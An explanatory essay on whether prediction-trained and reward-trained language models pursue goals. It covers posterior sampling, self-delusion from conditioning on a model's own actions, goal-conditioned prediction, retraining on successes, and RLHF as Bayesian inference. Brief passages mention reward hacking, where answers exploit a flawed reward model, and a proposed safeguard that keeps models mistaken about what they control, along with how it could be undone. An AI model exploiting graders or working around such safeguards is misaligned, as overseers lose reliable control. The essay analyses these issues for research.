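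In a task with several steps, an agent that walks left towards one supposed goal and then right towards another may reach neither. In the theoretical version of the method, the DPT therefore also receives its own earlier actions in the episode, as if the expert had taken them. Each action it draws narrows the options for the next, and the whole episode follows one task drawn from the posterior, for the same reason that an exact rollout follows one writer. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the transformer as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, sampling one task and following the best policy for it. Lee and colleagues prove that if the transformer fits its training distribution exactly, its behaviour has exactly the distribution of posterior sampling. Their experiments with several steps used a simpler version that only approximates this.

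In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 209 training tasks in 10 domains, including robot control, heating and driving. They tested their 928-million-parameter transformer on 46 tasks it hadn't been trained on, after showing it up to 2,500 steps of an expert performing each one. In four of the domains it reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's performance. With no demonstrations it did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but fell behind on two sets of robot manipulation tasks. Its action predictions narrowed as the record grew, as a posterior sampler's would, but Polubarov and colleagues describe its ability to explore new tasks as limited.

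### Seeking reward without exact posteriors

A narrowing forecast is weak evidence of posterior sampling, because many learning rules become more certain with more data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports stricter tests. For fixed slot machines with known noise, an exact Bayesian agent needs only the number of plays and the total payout of each machine. The researchers sorted the records by size of payout, or replaced individual payouts while keeping each machine's average almost unchanged. The DPT's forecasts changed systematically in every test, whereas an exact posterior sampler's would not have.

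Chen and colleagues also tested the martingale property, which requires that simulated plays leave the forecast unchanged on average. Because the DPT predicts only actions and cannot simulate payouts, they built two variants that predict both. One failed every martingale test, and the other passed only two.

Each test used 5,000 records or continuations, enough to detect even small errors, so the extremely low p-values don't measure how large the errors were. The sorted records are also unusual, because they look like results from machines that pay more and more over time. A Bayesian agent whose prior allowed for changing machines would be right to react to them. But the machines in the DPT's training tasks never changed, so its reaction is still evidence against the claim that it had learned the posterior for those tasks. Chen and colleagues also redesigned the network so that order could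 not affect its forecasts, and it still failed the remaining tests.

The variant that came closest to passing the martingale tests had learned to continue records of Thompson sampling. On machines with normally distributed payouts, it lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling. A system can therefore pursue reward well by drawing from forecasts that are only roughly Bayesian. Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy (2020) had already proved a similar result in *Distilled Thompson Sampling*, for a network that learns to imitate Thompson sampling by maximising the likelihood of Thompson sampling's actions. The network's regret is comparable to that of Thompson sampling, up to the sum of the imitation errors at each step, so small errors add up but don't make later decisions progressively worse.

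### Preferences written as probabilities

In these examples, the agent draws from a belief about which action is best. Researchers have also turned planning into an inference problem by representing preferences as probabilities.

In *planning as inference*, we invent an event called "success" and stipulate that actions with higher expected rewards make it more probable. We then suppose that success has occurred and use Bayes' rule to infer which action led to it:

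P(action | success) ∝ P(action) × e^(β × expected reward)

β sets how strongly reward affects the probabilities. In the example of the two slot machines, if the actions have equal prior probabilities, the probability of A is 0.58 when β = 1 and 0.97 when β = 10.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the result generally has little to do with the agent's real probability that an action is best. If A had paid 300 times in 400 plays and B 100 times in 400, it would be practically certain that A is better, but the formula with β = 1 would give A a probability of only 0.62.

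The difference matters most when an agent needs to explore. In an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, one action gives 1 point, many others give slightly less, and one unknown action is equally likely to be one that always gives 2 points or one that always gives −2. A single try shows which. Thompson sampling has a 50% chance of trying the unknown action on each play until it does, and loses 2 points on average in total compared with always taking the best action. The best possible strategy tries it immediately and loses 1.5 on average. The formula uses only the unknown action's expected reward, which is zero, so with 1,000 known actions and β = 1, it tries that action about once in 2,700 plays.

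In this formula, e^(β × expected reward) takes the place of the evidence in Bayes' rule. The output therefore looks like a posterior, but this term expresses a preference rather than a probability estimated from data. Actions drawn from the distribution reflect that preference as well as the system's beliefs about the world. Fine-tuning a language model on reward has a similar interpretation.

*Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes an animal's preferences as expectations. The animal's model of the world gives high probability to the sensations the animal needs, such as those of a normal body temperature. When the animal is cold, its sensations conflict with this expectation. Because that part of the model stays fixed, the animal resolves the conflict by moving somewhere warmer rather than by revising the expectation.

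Some supporters conclude that a mind needs no desires in addition to its beliefs, because predictions can do the work of both. Critics reply that the theory keeps desires and calls them predictions. The slot machines show what is at stake. Suppose an active inference agent "expects" a coin on each play with probability 0.9. It also has ordinary forecasts, learned from the record, of 0.67 for machine A and 0.33 for B. To compare the machines, it averages the logarithm of the expected probabilities, weighted by the forecasts:

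A: 0.67 × ln 0.9 + 0.33 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.84

B: 0.33 × ln 0.9 + 0.67 × ln 0.1 ≈ −1.57

The agent favours A because A's score is higher. It thus gives the same event two probabilities. If A stops paying, the forecast for A falls but the 0.9 doesn't change. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs, which we change to fit the world, from desires, which we act on by changing the world to fit them. By that standard the 0.9 is a desire. An agent that valued a coin at ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2 units of utility, would rank the machines the same way.

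Critics have asked why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark, quiet place. The usual answer is that it expects to eat and move about. This answer works only if the creature keeps that expectation despite evidence against it, which again makes the expectation resemble a desire.

Active inference adds more than new vocabulary. Its full formula includes a bonus for actions expected to provide information, so an agent that follows it would behave differently from one that values only coins. (Here the bonus is the same for both machines, because their posteriors mirror each other.) But the theory doesn't support the argument that language models pursue nothing. If its fixed expectations count as beliefs, a system made only of beliefs can pursue a goal. If they count as desires, the theory doesn't cover systems that have only beliefs.

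### What the belief is about

The draws in these cases differ in what they are draws of. After the same eight plays, an agent with the same posterior can answer several questions about the machines:

| Belief about | Probabilities | Effect of acting on a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A's next play will pay | Pays 0.67, doesn't pay 0.33 | Writes down an imagined result |
| Which machine is better | A 0.90, B 0.10 | Tends to earn coins |
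| What a player who knows the machines and wants to lose would play | A 0.10, B 0.90 | Tends to avoid coins |

A draw from the first belief resembles a weather forecast. A draw from the second is a report that A is probably better. If something carries it out, it is also a decision to play A. The third belief is just as accurate as the second, but acting on it works against the second player's aim. Whether sampling pursues a goal therefore depends on which question the belief answers and whether something acts on the answer.

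A forecaster of the first kind can still be part of a system that pursues a goal. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news site choosing which new articles to show its readers. A model trained on earlier days predicts how readers respond. For each decision, the program uses the model to sample all the unobserved responses, including those of future readers and those to articles the site didn't show. It then finds the policy that would do best on the observed and sampled responses together, and shows the article that this policy picks.

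For the slot machines, the program could continue each machine's record with a long imagined rollout. The share of payouts in A's rollout would settle at a value drawn from Beta(4, 2), and the share in B's at one drawn from Beta(2, 4). Playing the machine with the higher share is then Thompson sampling. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on regret that depends on the predictive model only through its prediction loss. Reducing the model's log loss therefore lowers this limit, even though the model predicts only responses. The goal enters this method in the step that picks the best policy. A DPT has no separate step for this, because training has built the comparison into the forecast.

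Small differences in the question also matter. Suppose the casino adds a button that pays no coins but lights a lamp over the better machine. Someone planning 1,000 plays should press it first. Pressing it uses up one play, worth at most 0.67 coins on average, and every later play can go to the better machine. Thompson sampling never presses the button because, as Russo and Van Roy note, it takes only actions that could turn out to be the best one. An expert who knew the machines would never need the lamp. A DPT trained on the best action in each task would not press the button either, because the button would never appear as a label.

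If a predictor were trained on records of sensible players who did *not* know the machines, it would press the button, because those players pressed it. Both predictors draw from a forecast of somebody's next action, but only this one gathers information before it plays. Pressing the button is therefore evidence about whose behaviour a predictor forecasts, but it doesn't show that one predictor has a goal and the other has none.

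Language models trained on human text mostly predict people who have incomplete information and aims of their own. When a base model continues a negotiation in which the other party's replies are real, it draws each message from a belief about what the negotiator would write next. If the other party rejects an offer, the rejection enters the context, the posterior changes, and the model writes a message that takes a different approach. The conversation then moves towards a deal for the same reason that a DPT's plays move towards the better machine.

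### Whose goal it is

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and say that the sampler contributes only accurate forecasts, and that the goal belongs to something else. In Ortega and Braun's derivation, the designer decides what is desirable and builds it into the experts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the goal is in the training labels. If the labels had been the worst actions, the same network would lose coins just as reliably. In the negotiation, the goal belongs to the simulated character.

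However, the fact that a goal came from outside a system doesn't show that the system lacks it. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning also gets its goal from its developers, who could have rewarded it for losing. If that meant the program pursued nothing, no trained system would pursue anything.

The reply makes a real claim only if it predicts different behaviour. For example, a character's goal should disappear when the prompt calls for a different character. A DPT has no other character to switch to, because the source in all its training data is a player who takes the best action. It pursues reward in every context it was built for, so attributing that pursuit to a simulated expert doesn't change the behaviour we should expect. porby's argument for goal agnosticism relies on varied training data, so it doesn't cover such a system.

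The two accounts also make different predictions when the source's behaviour stops serving the goal. Suppose every expert behind the training labels superstitiously refuses to play machines with red handles, and a new casino has a red-handled machine that pays far more than the rest. A system that only forecasts the expert should keep avoiding that machine even if it has paid repeatedly in the record, while a system that pursues coins should start to play it. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a DPT on labels from an imperfect source, another trained agent, and it performed about as well as a DPT trained on the true best actions. This doesn't separate the two accounts, because the agent that supplied the labels was already good at the task.

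Even if the model clearly avoided the red machine, we could say either that it forecasts a superstitious expert or that its goal is to win coins without touching anything red. The goal description becomes less useful as the source makes more mistakes. A base model that continues a weak chess player's record should reproduce many different blunders typical of that player. No simple goal would explain them all, so describing the model as forecasting the player would predict its moves better than any goal we could attribute to it. A nearly perfect player makes few blunders, so the two descriptions predict nearly the same moves, and we could tell them apart only by the model's behaviour in other contexts.

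## What happens when a model treats its own actions as evidence

A program that samples its actions from a prediction of what an expert would do can earn reward, as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer did. But it can fail even when the prediction is exact, because it may treat its own past actions as evidence of what the expert knows, when only the expert's actions are.

### The prize and the frog

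*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a choice between two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

The model predicts new records perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once a record shows that the expert opened box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty. This is correct because the expert never finds a frog.

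Now the model takes the expert's place. A program draws a box from the model's forecast, gets box 1, and adds "box 1" to the record. The model again forecasts the prize with certainty, as it would have if the program had drawn box 2. But the draw didn't depend on where the prize is, so the true chance is one half. In this mistake, called *self-delusion*, the model treats its own sampled action as evidence about a hidden fact it never observed. A larger network or more records of the expert wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the expert correctly.

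### Conditioning and intervening

The mistake comes from *conditioning* on the action, which means treating it as a clue to whatever caused it. The program should instead treat the action as an *intervention*, something that can affect what happens next but carries no information about what was already the case. Ortega and colleagues write this as do(action). If the source is the arrangement of the boxes, the two posteriors after an action and its result are

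conditioning: P(source | action, result) ∝ P(source) × P(action | source) × P(result | source, action)

intervening: P(source | do(action), result) ∝ P(source) × P(result | source, action)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the factor P(action | source), the probability that the expert would take this action under that source. Before the program opens box 1, "prize in box 1" and "prize in box 2" each have a prior of 0.5. Conditioning multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. Intervening leaves both at 0.5, so the forecast of a prize is 0.5.

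Suppose the program opens the box and finds the frog. Intervening leads to the correct conclusion that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives both arrangements zero probability, because the expert never finds a frog, so Bayes' rule no longer determines an answer.

Self-delusion can grow over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that imitates this expert by conditioning treats its own plays as evidence of which machine is best. Each time it plays machine 3, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A loss divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25, or 3, so they double every time the agent plays machine 3 and loses.

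In one run, the agent played machine 3 in 19 of 20 plays and won 5 times, though machine 3 was not the best. The conditioning formula then gave odds of about 31 billion to one for machine 3 against a machine the agent had never tried, while the intervening formula gave odds of about one to 20,000. Over three runs each, the conditioning agent settled on a wrong machine twice, while the intervening agent was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run. Six runs are only an illustration, but the doubling follows from the formula.

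### When conditioning does no harm

If the model has the information the expert had, the two formulas give the same forecast. For example, if the model's input includes "the prize is in box 1", anybody's choice of box adds no information. The forecasts differ only slightly if the observations soon reveal the source.

Conditioning on an action is also right if the action comes first and determines the hidden fact. If an assistant puts the prize into whichever box the player picks, the player can infer from the pick where the prize is. A rollout in pure text is similar, since nobody fixed the writer in advance and the sampled tokens determine who it is. Conditioning becomes a problem when the text concerns facts that its tokens can't determine, or when somebody else replies.

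Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a conversation and the model writes the second. To predict the fourth, the model should use the user's words, but not its own, as evidence about what the user knows and wants. Chat models receive markers that separate the speakers, so they could learn this distinction. But predicting recorded human conversations doesn't teach it, because both speakers in those conversations usually had reasons for what they said.

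Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, *counterfactual teaching*, that does teach it. At each step the model forecasts the expert's action, and a program draws an action from this forecast and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the log loss scores the forecast against that. The record continues with the model's own action and its real result. In the box game, half of these records contain a frog, so the model learns to forecast a prize with probability 0.5. It still conditions on everything in the record, but its past actions now carry no information about the source. The records used to train the Decision-Pretrained Transformer were similar, because they came from players who had not been told the best action.

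Counterfactual teaching needs an expert present during training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because they don't show what would have happened if the model had chosen differently from the expert. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning to act from such recordings alone an open problem.

### Language models that build on their own text

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies this to invented facts. A language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper might draw the name "Maxwell" at random. Because people who name an author in the training text usually know who it is, the model then continues as if Maxwell were the author, and may add details that fit.

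Models don't always build on their guesses. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) reports an example in which a model was asked which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The model named the Oder instead of the Oker, then said in the same sentence that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. In this case, the model's other knowledge outweighed the evidence from its own guess.

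Self-delusion of the prize-or-frog kind doesn't fully explain why Gemma became more confident after seeing its own earlier answer in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, though the result looks like it. The error came from seeing the answer, since Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average when the answer was hidden and there was no advice. But if Gemma had merely mistaken its answer for an informed person's, an answer attributed to another model should have swayed it at least as much, because that would have been new information. Gemma was swayed less by the other model's answer than by its own.

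*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests how a model's past mistakes affect its later work. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and in every turn the model had to add the number for a given word to a running total. To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of a long prompt, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger this share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at that turn when the history had no errors, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate.

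The prompt in this task contains every number, so a predictor has to infer only how reliable the writer is. In the two-player example, a bad move raises the predicted chance of further bad moves, because it is evidence that the careless player is playing. Likewise, an exact posterior sampler that made a mistake by chance would go on to make more. Its output would match how records containing mistakes tend to continue, but this is a poor way to add numbers. Sinha and colleagues give a similar explanation, though their experiment doesn't show that the models represent a careless writer.

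Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were trained with reinforcement learning, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes models aim to succeed at the task rather than to produce a likely continuation. The models' reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, so they may instead work out each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first, which fits the second explanation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a related finding by Laban and colleagues that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

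Reasoning text can mislead a model too. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text. They cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to pick a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, long before the model stated a decision in the text. When the researchers inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced move followed the inserted text.

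A model has to rely on its reasoning for the reasoning to be useful, but this lets a wrong statement in the reasoning determine the action even when the prompt contains the facts. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, gpt-oss-20b moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. So a model doesn't always act on information it can state. Because gpt-oss-20b is post-trained, this problem isn't limited to pure predictors.

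### Asking a predictor for success

A developer can train a model on records of both good and bad play, each labelled with its outcome, instead of training it to imitate an expert. The developer then puts the desired outcome in the prompt and samples actions from the model's predictions. This is called *goal-conditioned prediction*. One example is the *Decision Transformer*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It learns from records of states, actions and the reward still to come, and a user asks for good play by entering a high reward.

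Such a model predicts what successful players did, which may not be what leads to success. The blog post *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents* describes a hypothetical 1,000 people who try to turn $1,000 into $10,000. Five invest carefully, and all succeed. The other 995 buy lottery tickets, and 45 succeed. Since 90% of the 50 successful people bought lottery tickets, a perfect predictor will predict lottery tickets if it is conditioned on somebody having made $10,000. The post's remedy is to divide the probability of each action among successful people by its probability among everyone. This gives 0.1/0.005, or 20, for careful investment and 0.9/0.995, or about 0.9, for the lottery.

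This correction isn't enough when success takes several steps. In a game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The players in the training records pick at random.

Out of eight typical games, four open with a diamond, and one of those is a win. The other four open with a heart, and two of those are wins. A predictor conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond one time in three. Dividing by each opening's frequency doesn't change this, because both openings are equally common.

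Yet the predictor would win every time it opened with a diamond, because the only winners who opened that way played two more diamonds, and it would do the same. Its opening forecast reflects the random players' success rate of one in four. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*, meaning that the model acts as if a less competent player will make its later moves. If we replace the one in four with the model's actual chance of winning, which is 1, Bayes' rule gives odds of 2:1 in favour of the diamond.

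Even then, the model would open with a heart a third of the time. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) therefore separates coherence from optimality. A coherent policy takes account of its own later actions in each choice it makes. An optimal policy must also take the best action every time, not just favour it.

The predictor loses half of the games it opens with a heart, even though its prompt says that the game was won. The random players who won with a heart were lucky, and copying their card does not reproduce their luck. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is self-delusion again. The developer chose to write "won" in the prompt, so the word is not evidence about hidden facts, but the predictor treats it as evidence.

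### Retraining on one's own wins

Suppose we let the conditioned predictor play, keep the games it wins, train it on those under log loss, and repeat. All of its diamond games win and half of its heart games do, so the odds of a diamond double in each round:

| Player | Odds of opening with a diamond rather than a heart | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 3/8 |
| Predictor conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 2/3 |
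| After one round of retraining | 1:1 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2:1 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4:1 | 9/10 |

If we count the original conditioning as the first round, then after *k* rounds

P(cards) ∝ P(cards among random players) × P(win | cards)^*k*

This is the forecast of what the random players would have played if the same three cards had won *k* separate games. It is also the formula from planning as inference, with *k* in place of β and the logarithm of the chance of winning as the reward. Karwowski and Douglas prove the general equivalence for environments in which each action has a fixed effect. More retraining acts like a lower temperature. If an action's effect depends on chance, the two procedures can give different results.

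Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy in any game with a win-or-lose outcome and finitely many steps, situations and actions. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every situation. The proof works backwards from the last move. Retraining favours the last moves that win most often, whatever came before them. Once the last moves have settled, each earlier move has a fixed chance of leading to a win, so the same argument applies.

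An action that wins twice as often as its rival will overtake it after 20 rounds, even if it starts out a million times less likely. But the theorem assumes exact probabilities. If a program samples 10,000 games per round, a one-in-a-million action probably won't occur in any of them, and retraining can't favour an action that isn't in the samples.

### Experiments with small transformers

Douglas and colleagues tested self-delusion with a padlock that opens when 15 switches match a code. Ten of the switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change. The experts in the training records know the whole code, but the model can learn only the ten fixed settings, so it has to guess the other five.

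In a smaller version with three unknown switches, a model had tried four of the eight possible settings after flipping each switch once. It still predicted with near certainty that the lock would open next, because an expert who flips a switch knows that it needs flipping.

In the main experiment, the KL divergence between the model's forecast of success and the true probabilities was 1.386 after training on the experts' records. A forecast that is certain of an event with a true probability of one in four would give the same value. Retraining the model on its own attempts, labelled with their real outcomes, corrected its forecasts much more than its play. The divergence fell to 0.177, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The experts' records were still valuable, since a model trained only on random attempts opened 0.05% of the locks.

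For predictor-policy incoherence, they trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, in a format like the Decision Transformer's. They had it play against random opponents with a prompt that specified victory, retrained it on 10,000 of its games, and did this twice. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5:

| Prompt and position | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
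|---|---|---|---|
| Victory specified, moves first | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Victory specified, moves second | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| No outcome specified, moves first | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| No outcome specified, moves second | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The model improved as predicted, but most of the gain came in the first round. A perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe and usually beats a random opponent, so 0.83 is well short of optimal. Incoherence for the first player fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only in the limit, but the experiment can't confirm that incoherence eventually vanishes.

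The rows with no outcome specified matter more for the question of goals. After retraining on games in which it always moved first, the model played better when moving first, even when nobody asked it to win. The aim of winning, which had been largely in the prompt, was now partly in the weights.

Karwowski and Douglas computed the effect of retraining directly in 140 small, randomly chosen environments, starting from a random policy. Over four rounds, return rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.978. Two quantities that both change steadily will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other, so this is weak evidence that lower incoherence caused the gains. They have not yet tested the theory on large sequence models.

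### From a predictor to an optimiser

The failures support part of the case against treating language models as agents. A model that predicts experts exactly can still play badly. It may act as if it knew things it doesn't, or avoid a winning plan because the people in its training data would have failed to carry it out. But a predictor that acts badly can still be pursuing a goal. Conditioned on winning, the card predictor wins two games in three, while the random players win three in eight. If the rules favoured other cards, and the predictor had records of play under those rules, it would favour those cards instead.

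The repair counts against the argument more directly. Every step is sampling or training on log loss, and the model only learns to predict the games in its training set. Yet the procedure turns a predictor of random players into a model that almost always plays the winning cards. If three hearts were the only sure win, the same procedure would produce a model that plays hearts. Log-loss training on a fixed corpus passed the earlier test for goal pursuit because the effects of a model's outputs play no part in that training, but here those effects determine which games the model learns from. LawZero's rule of consequence-invariant training would forbid the procedure for that reason.

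The selection can happen without anyone planning it. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up in a web corpus, the corpus will confirm that model's delusions for any model trained on it. For instance, an author's name that the first model invented would appear in the data as a fact. But people also choose what to publish. If they mostly post generated programs that run and advice that worked, a later base model learns from a sample already filtered by results. That would be a weak and uneven form of the same retraining, and its strength would depend on how much generated text the corpus contains and how strictly people selected it.

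Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could keep these limitations deliberately, by building training data that leaves a powerful model mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could complete. Such a safeguard would be easy to remove, because anyone who could run the model, record which attempts succeeded and train on them could start to undo it.

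## How reward training changes what a sample is

Retraining a predictor on its own winning games is a simple version of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to almost every model the public uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic checker. The four premises fit base models best, so the argument may not apply after this training. A well-known result suggests that it might, because the ideal outcome of the training is itself a Bayesian posterior.

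### Reward as a likelihood

If developers trained only for reward, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer and never give any other. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent this collapse, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

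Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Write p₀(x) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, and r(x) for the answer's reward. Training then maximises

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β sets the price of drifting. To find the best p, define

p\*(x) = p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) over all answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln p\*(x) − β ln p₀(x) + β ln Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms in p₀ cancel and leave

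J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the only optimum. p\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. It is also the formula from planning as inference, except that β now divides the reward, so a smaller β gives the reward more weight.

Suppose the base model gives a common answer with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, and only the rare one earns a reward, of 1. With β at 0.5, the base model scores 0.1. A model that always gave the rare answer would earn 1 but pay 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, for drifting. The optimum gives the rare answer with probability 0.45 and scores 0.25. Other values of β give other optima:

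| β | Factor by which the odds of the rare answer rise | Probability of the rare answer | Extra log loss on the base model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 2.26 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 6.70 |

Every row is an exact posterior, yet the first barely changes the base model and the last almost maximises reward. So we can't infer how hard a model optimises from the fact that it samples from a posterior. The Bayesian form hardly restricts the model, because any distribution q over answers that the base model can produce is the posterior for the reward r(x) = β ln(q(x)/p₀(x)).

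Korbak and colleagues conclude that inference describes fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning does. Training on reward without the penalty ruins the variety of a model's outputs, whereas methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability. Two outcomes with rewards of 3 and 1 then settle at probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, where reward divided by probability is 4 for both.

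These are good reasons to think in terms of distributions, but the goal remains. If we repeat the training with β at 0.5 and reward the common answer instead, the rare answer ends up with a probability of 0.015 rather than 0.45. Log-loss training on a fixed corpus gave the same model whatever effects its outputs would have, but here the outputs the model learns to give depend on the rewards they receive.

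### What reward is evidence of

In some cases the likelihood is a real one. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse. The system's target distribution gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is ordinary conditioning on the text containing no curse words, and a program can do it by discarding any sample that contains one and drawing again.

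*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2023) applies conditioning from the start of training. The model learns under log loss to imitate internet text together with a score for how well each passage fits human preferences. A user can then ask for text with a high score. This worked better than the other methods the thesis compares for using feedback in pre-training. The method is goal-conditioned prediction, like asking a Decision Transformer for a high reward.

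A graded reward is harder to read as evidence. In the usual reward model, a difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the odds by 2.7, the weight of one such judgement. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.7 ten times over, as if ten people had independently agreed, though no such people were consulted. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of evidence depends on the process that produced it, whereas here developers choose β to get the outputs they want. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* accordingly calls e^(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood".

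Any evidence that reward training provides is about what the grader will approve of, which may differ from what is true or what the developers wanted. An answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model gains probability in the same way as a good answer.

Reporting differs from pursuing in whether the answers' scores determine their weights in training, and log loss can be used for either. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL* treats prompting with examples, fine-tuning and reward training as one procedure, in which developers define a posterior and then train or prompt a model to approximate it. Suppose we draw 100 answers from the base model, 90 common and 10 rare, and train on them under log loss with each rare answer counting 7.4 times. The rare answers then have 74 of the 164 units of weight, so the model learns to give them with probability 0.45, as it would under reward training with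 β at 0.5.

The equivalence holds for the ideal target, which practical algorithms only approximate. If the base model almost never produces a good answer, training also has nothing to give extra weight to, and the paper concludes that developers can hardly avoid training on demonstrations first. Korbak and colleagues mention another gap between theory and practice. In RLHF experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and they don't explain why. The formula gives this relation if the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, because the gain in reward is then σ²/β and the divergence is σ²/(2β²). However, the formula only describes where training should end, not how the model changes along the way.

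### Better answers, worse predictions

A model that has moved towards reward should predict ordinary text less well, as the last column of the table shows. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, encyclopedia articles and news. The RLHF versions predicted all of them worse. Surprisingly, they were also worse at predicting conversations with chat assistants, which resemble what they had learned to write. Training both versions further on each collection didn't close the gap.

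*BehaviorBox* (2025) found a similar overall decline in prediction after post-training. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a *perplexity* (*e* raised to the average log loss, so lower is better) more than 4 points higher than the base model's. But the chat version predicted better in 17 of the 26 kinds of context where the two differed clearly. Post-trained models were better at predicting conversational phrases such as "have a word with".

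Li and colleagues also found that RLHF models predict their own text with far more confidence than text written by people. When continuing its own output, an RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. On human-written text, the RLHF models spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models did.

To see how this certainty affects whole answers, the researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that base and RLHF models used a similar variety of wording overall. Even so, the most common stretch of about ten words appeared in an average of 60 of the 100 RLHF answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a stretch as long as a sentence. These *anchor spans* came in the same order in each answer, with freer text in between, like the headings of an outline.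 The base model's answers to the same prompts did not share this structure.

Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF models use the anchor spans to plan. They trained linear readouts to predict a model's later tokens from its activations, and the readouts did better for the RLHF model, up to three tokens beyond the next one. This is weak evidence of planning because, as the researchers recognise, more predictable text is easier to forecast whether or not the model planned it.

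Li and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a trade-off between acting and predicting. A good predictor has to preserve the uncertainty of the text it predicts, whereas an agent carrying out a long task has to know roughly what it will do later, so it benefits from making its own future predictable. This point about agents recalls Velleman's view of intention. Rewarding a model for coherent long answers may give it a reason, which a base model lacks, to prefer forecasts of itself that come true. However, Li and colleagues tested only models from 2023 and 2024, and they don't prove that every capable agent must predict badly.

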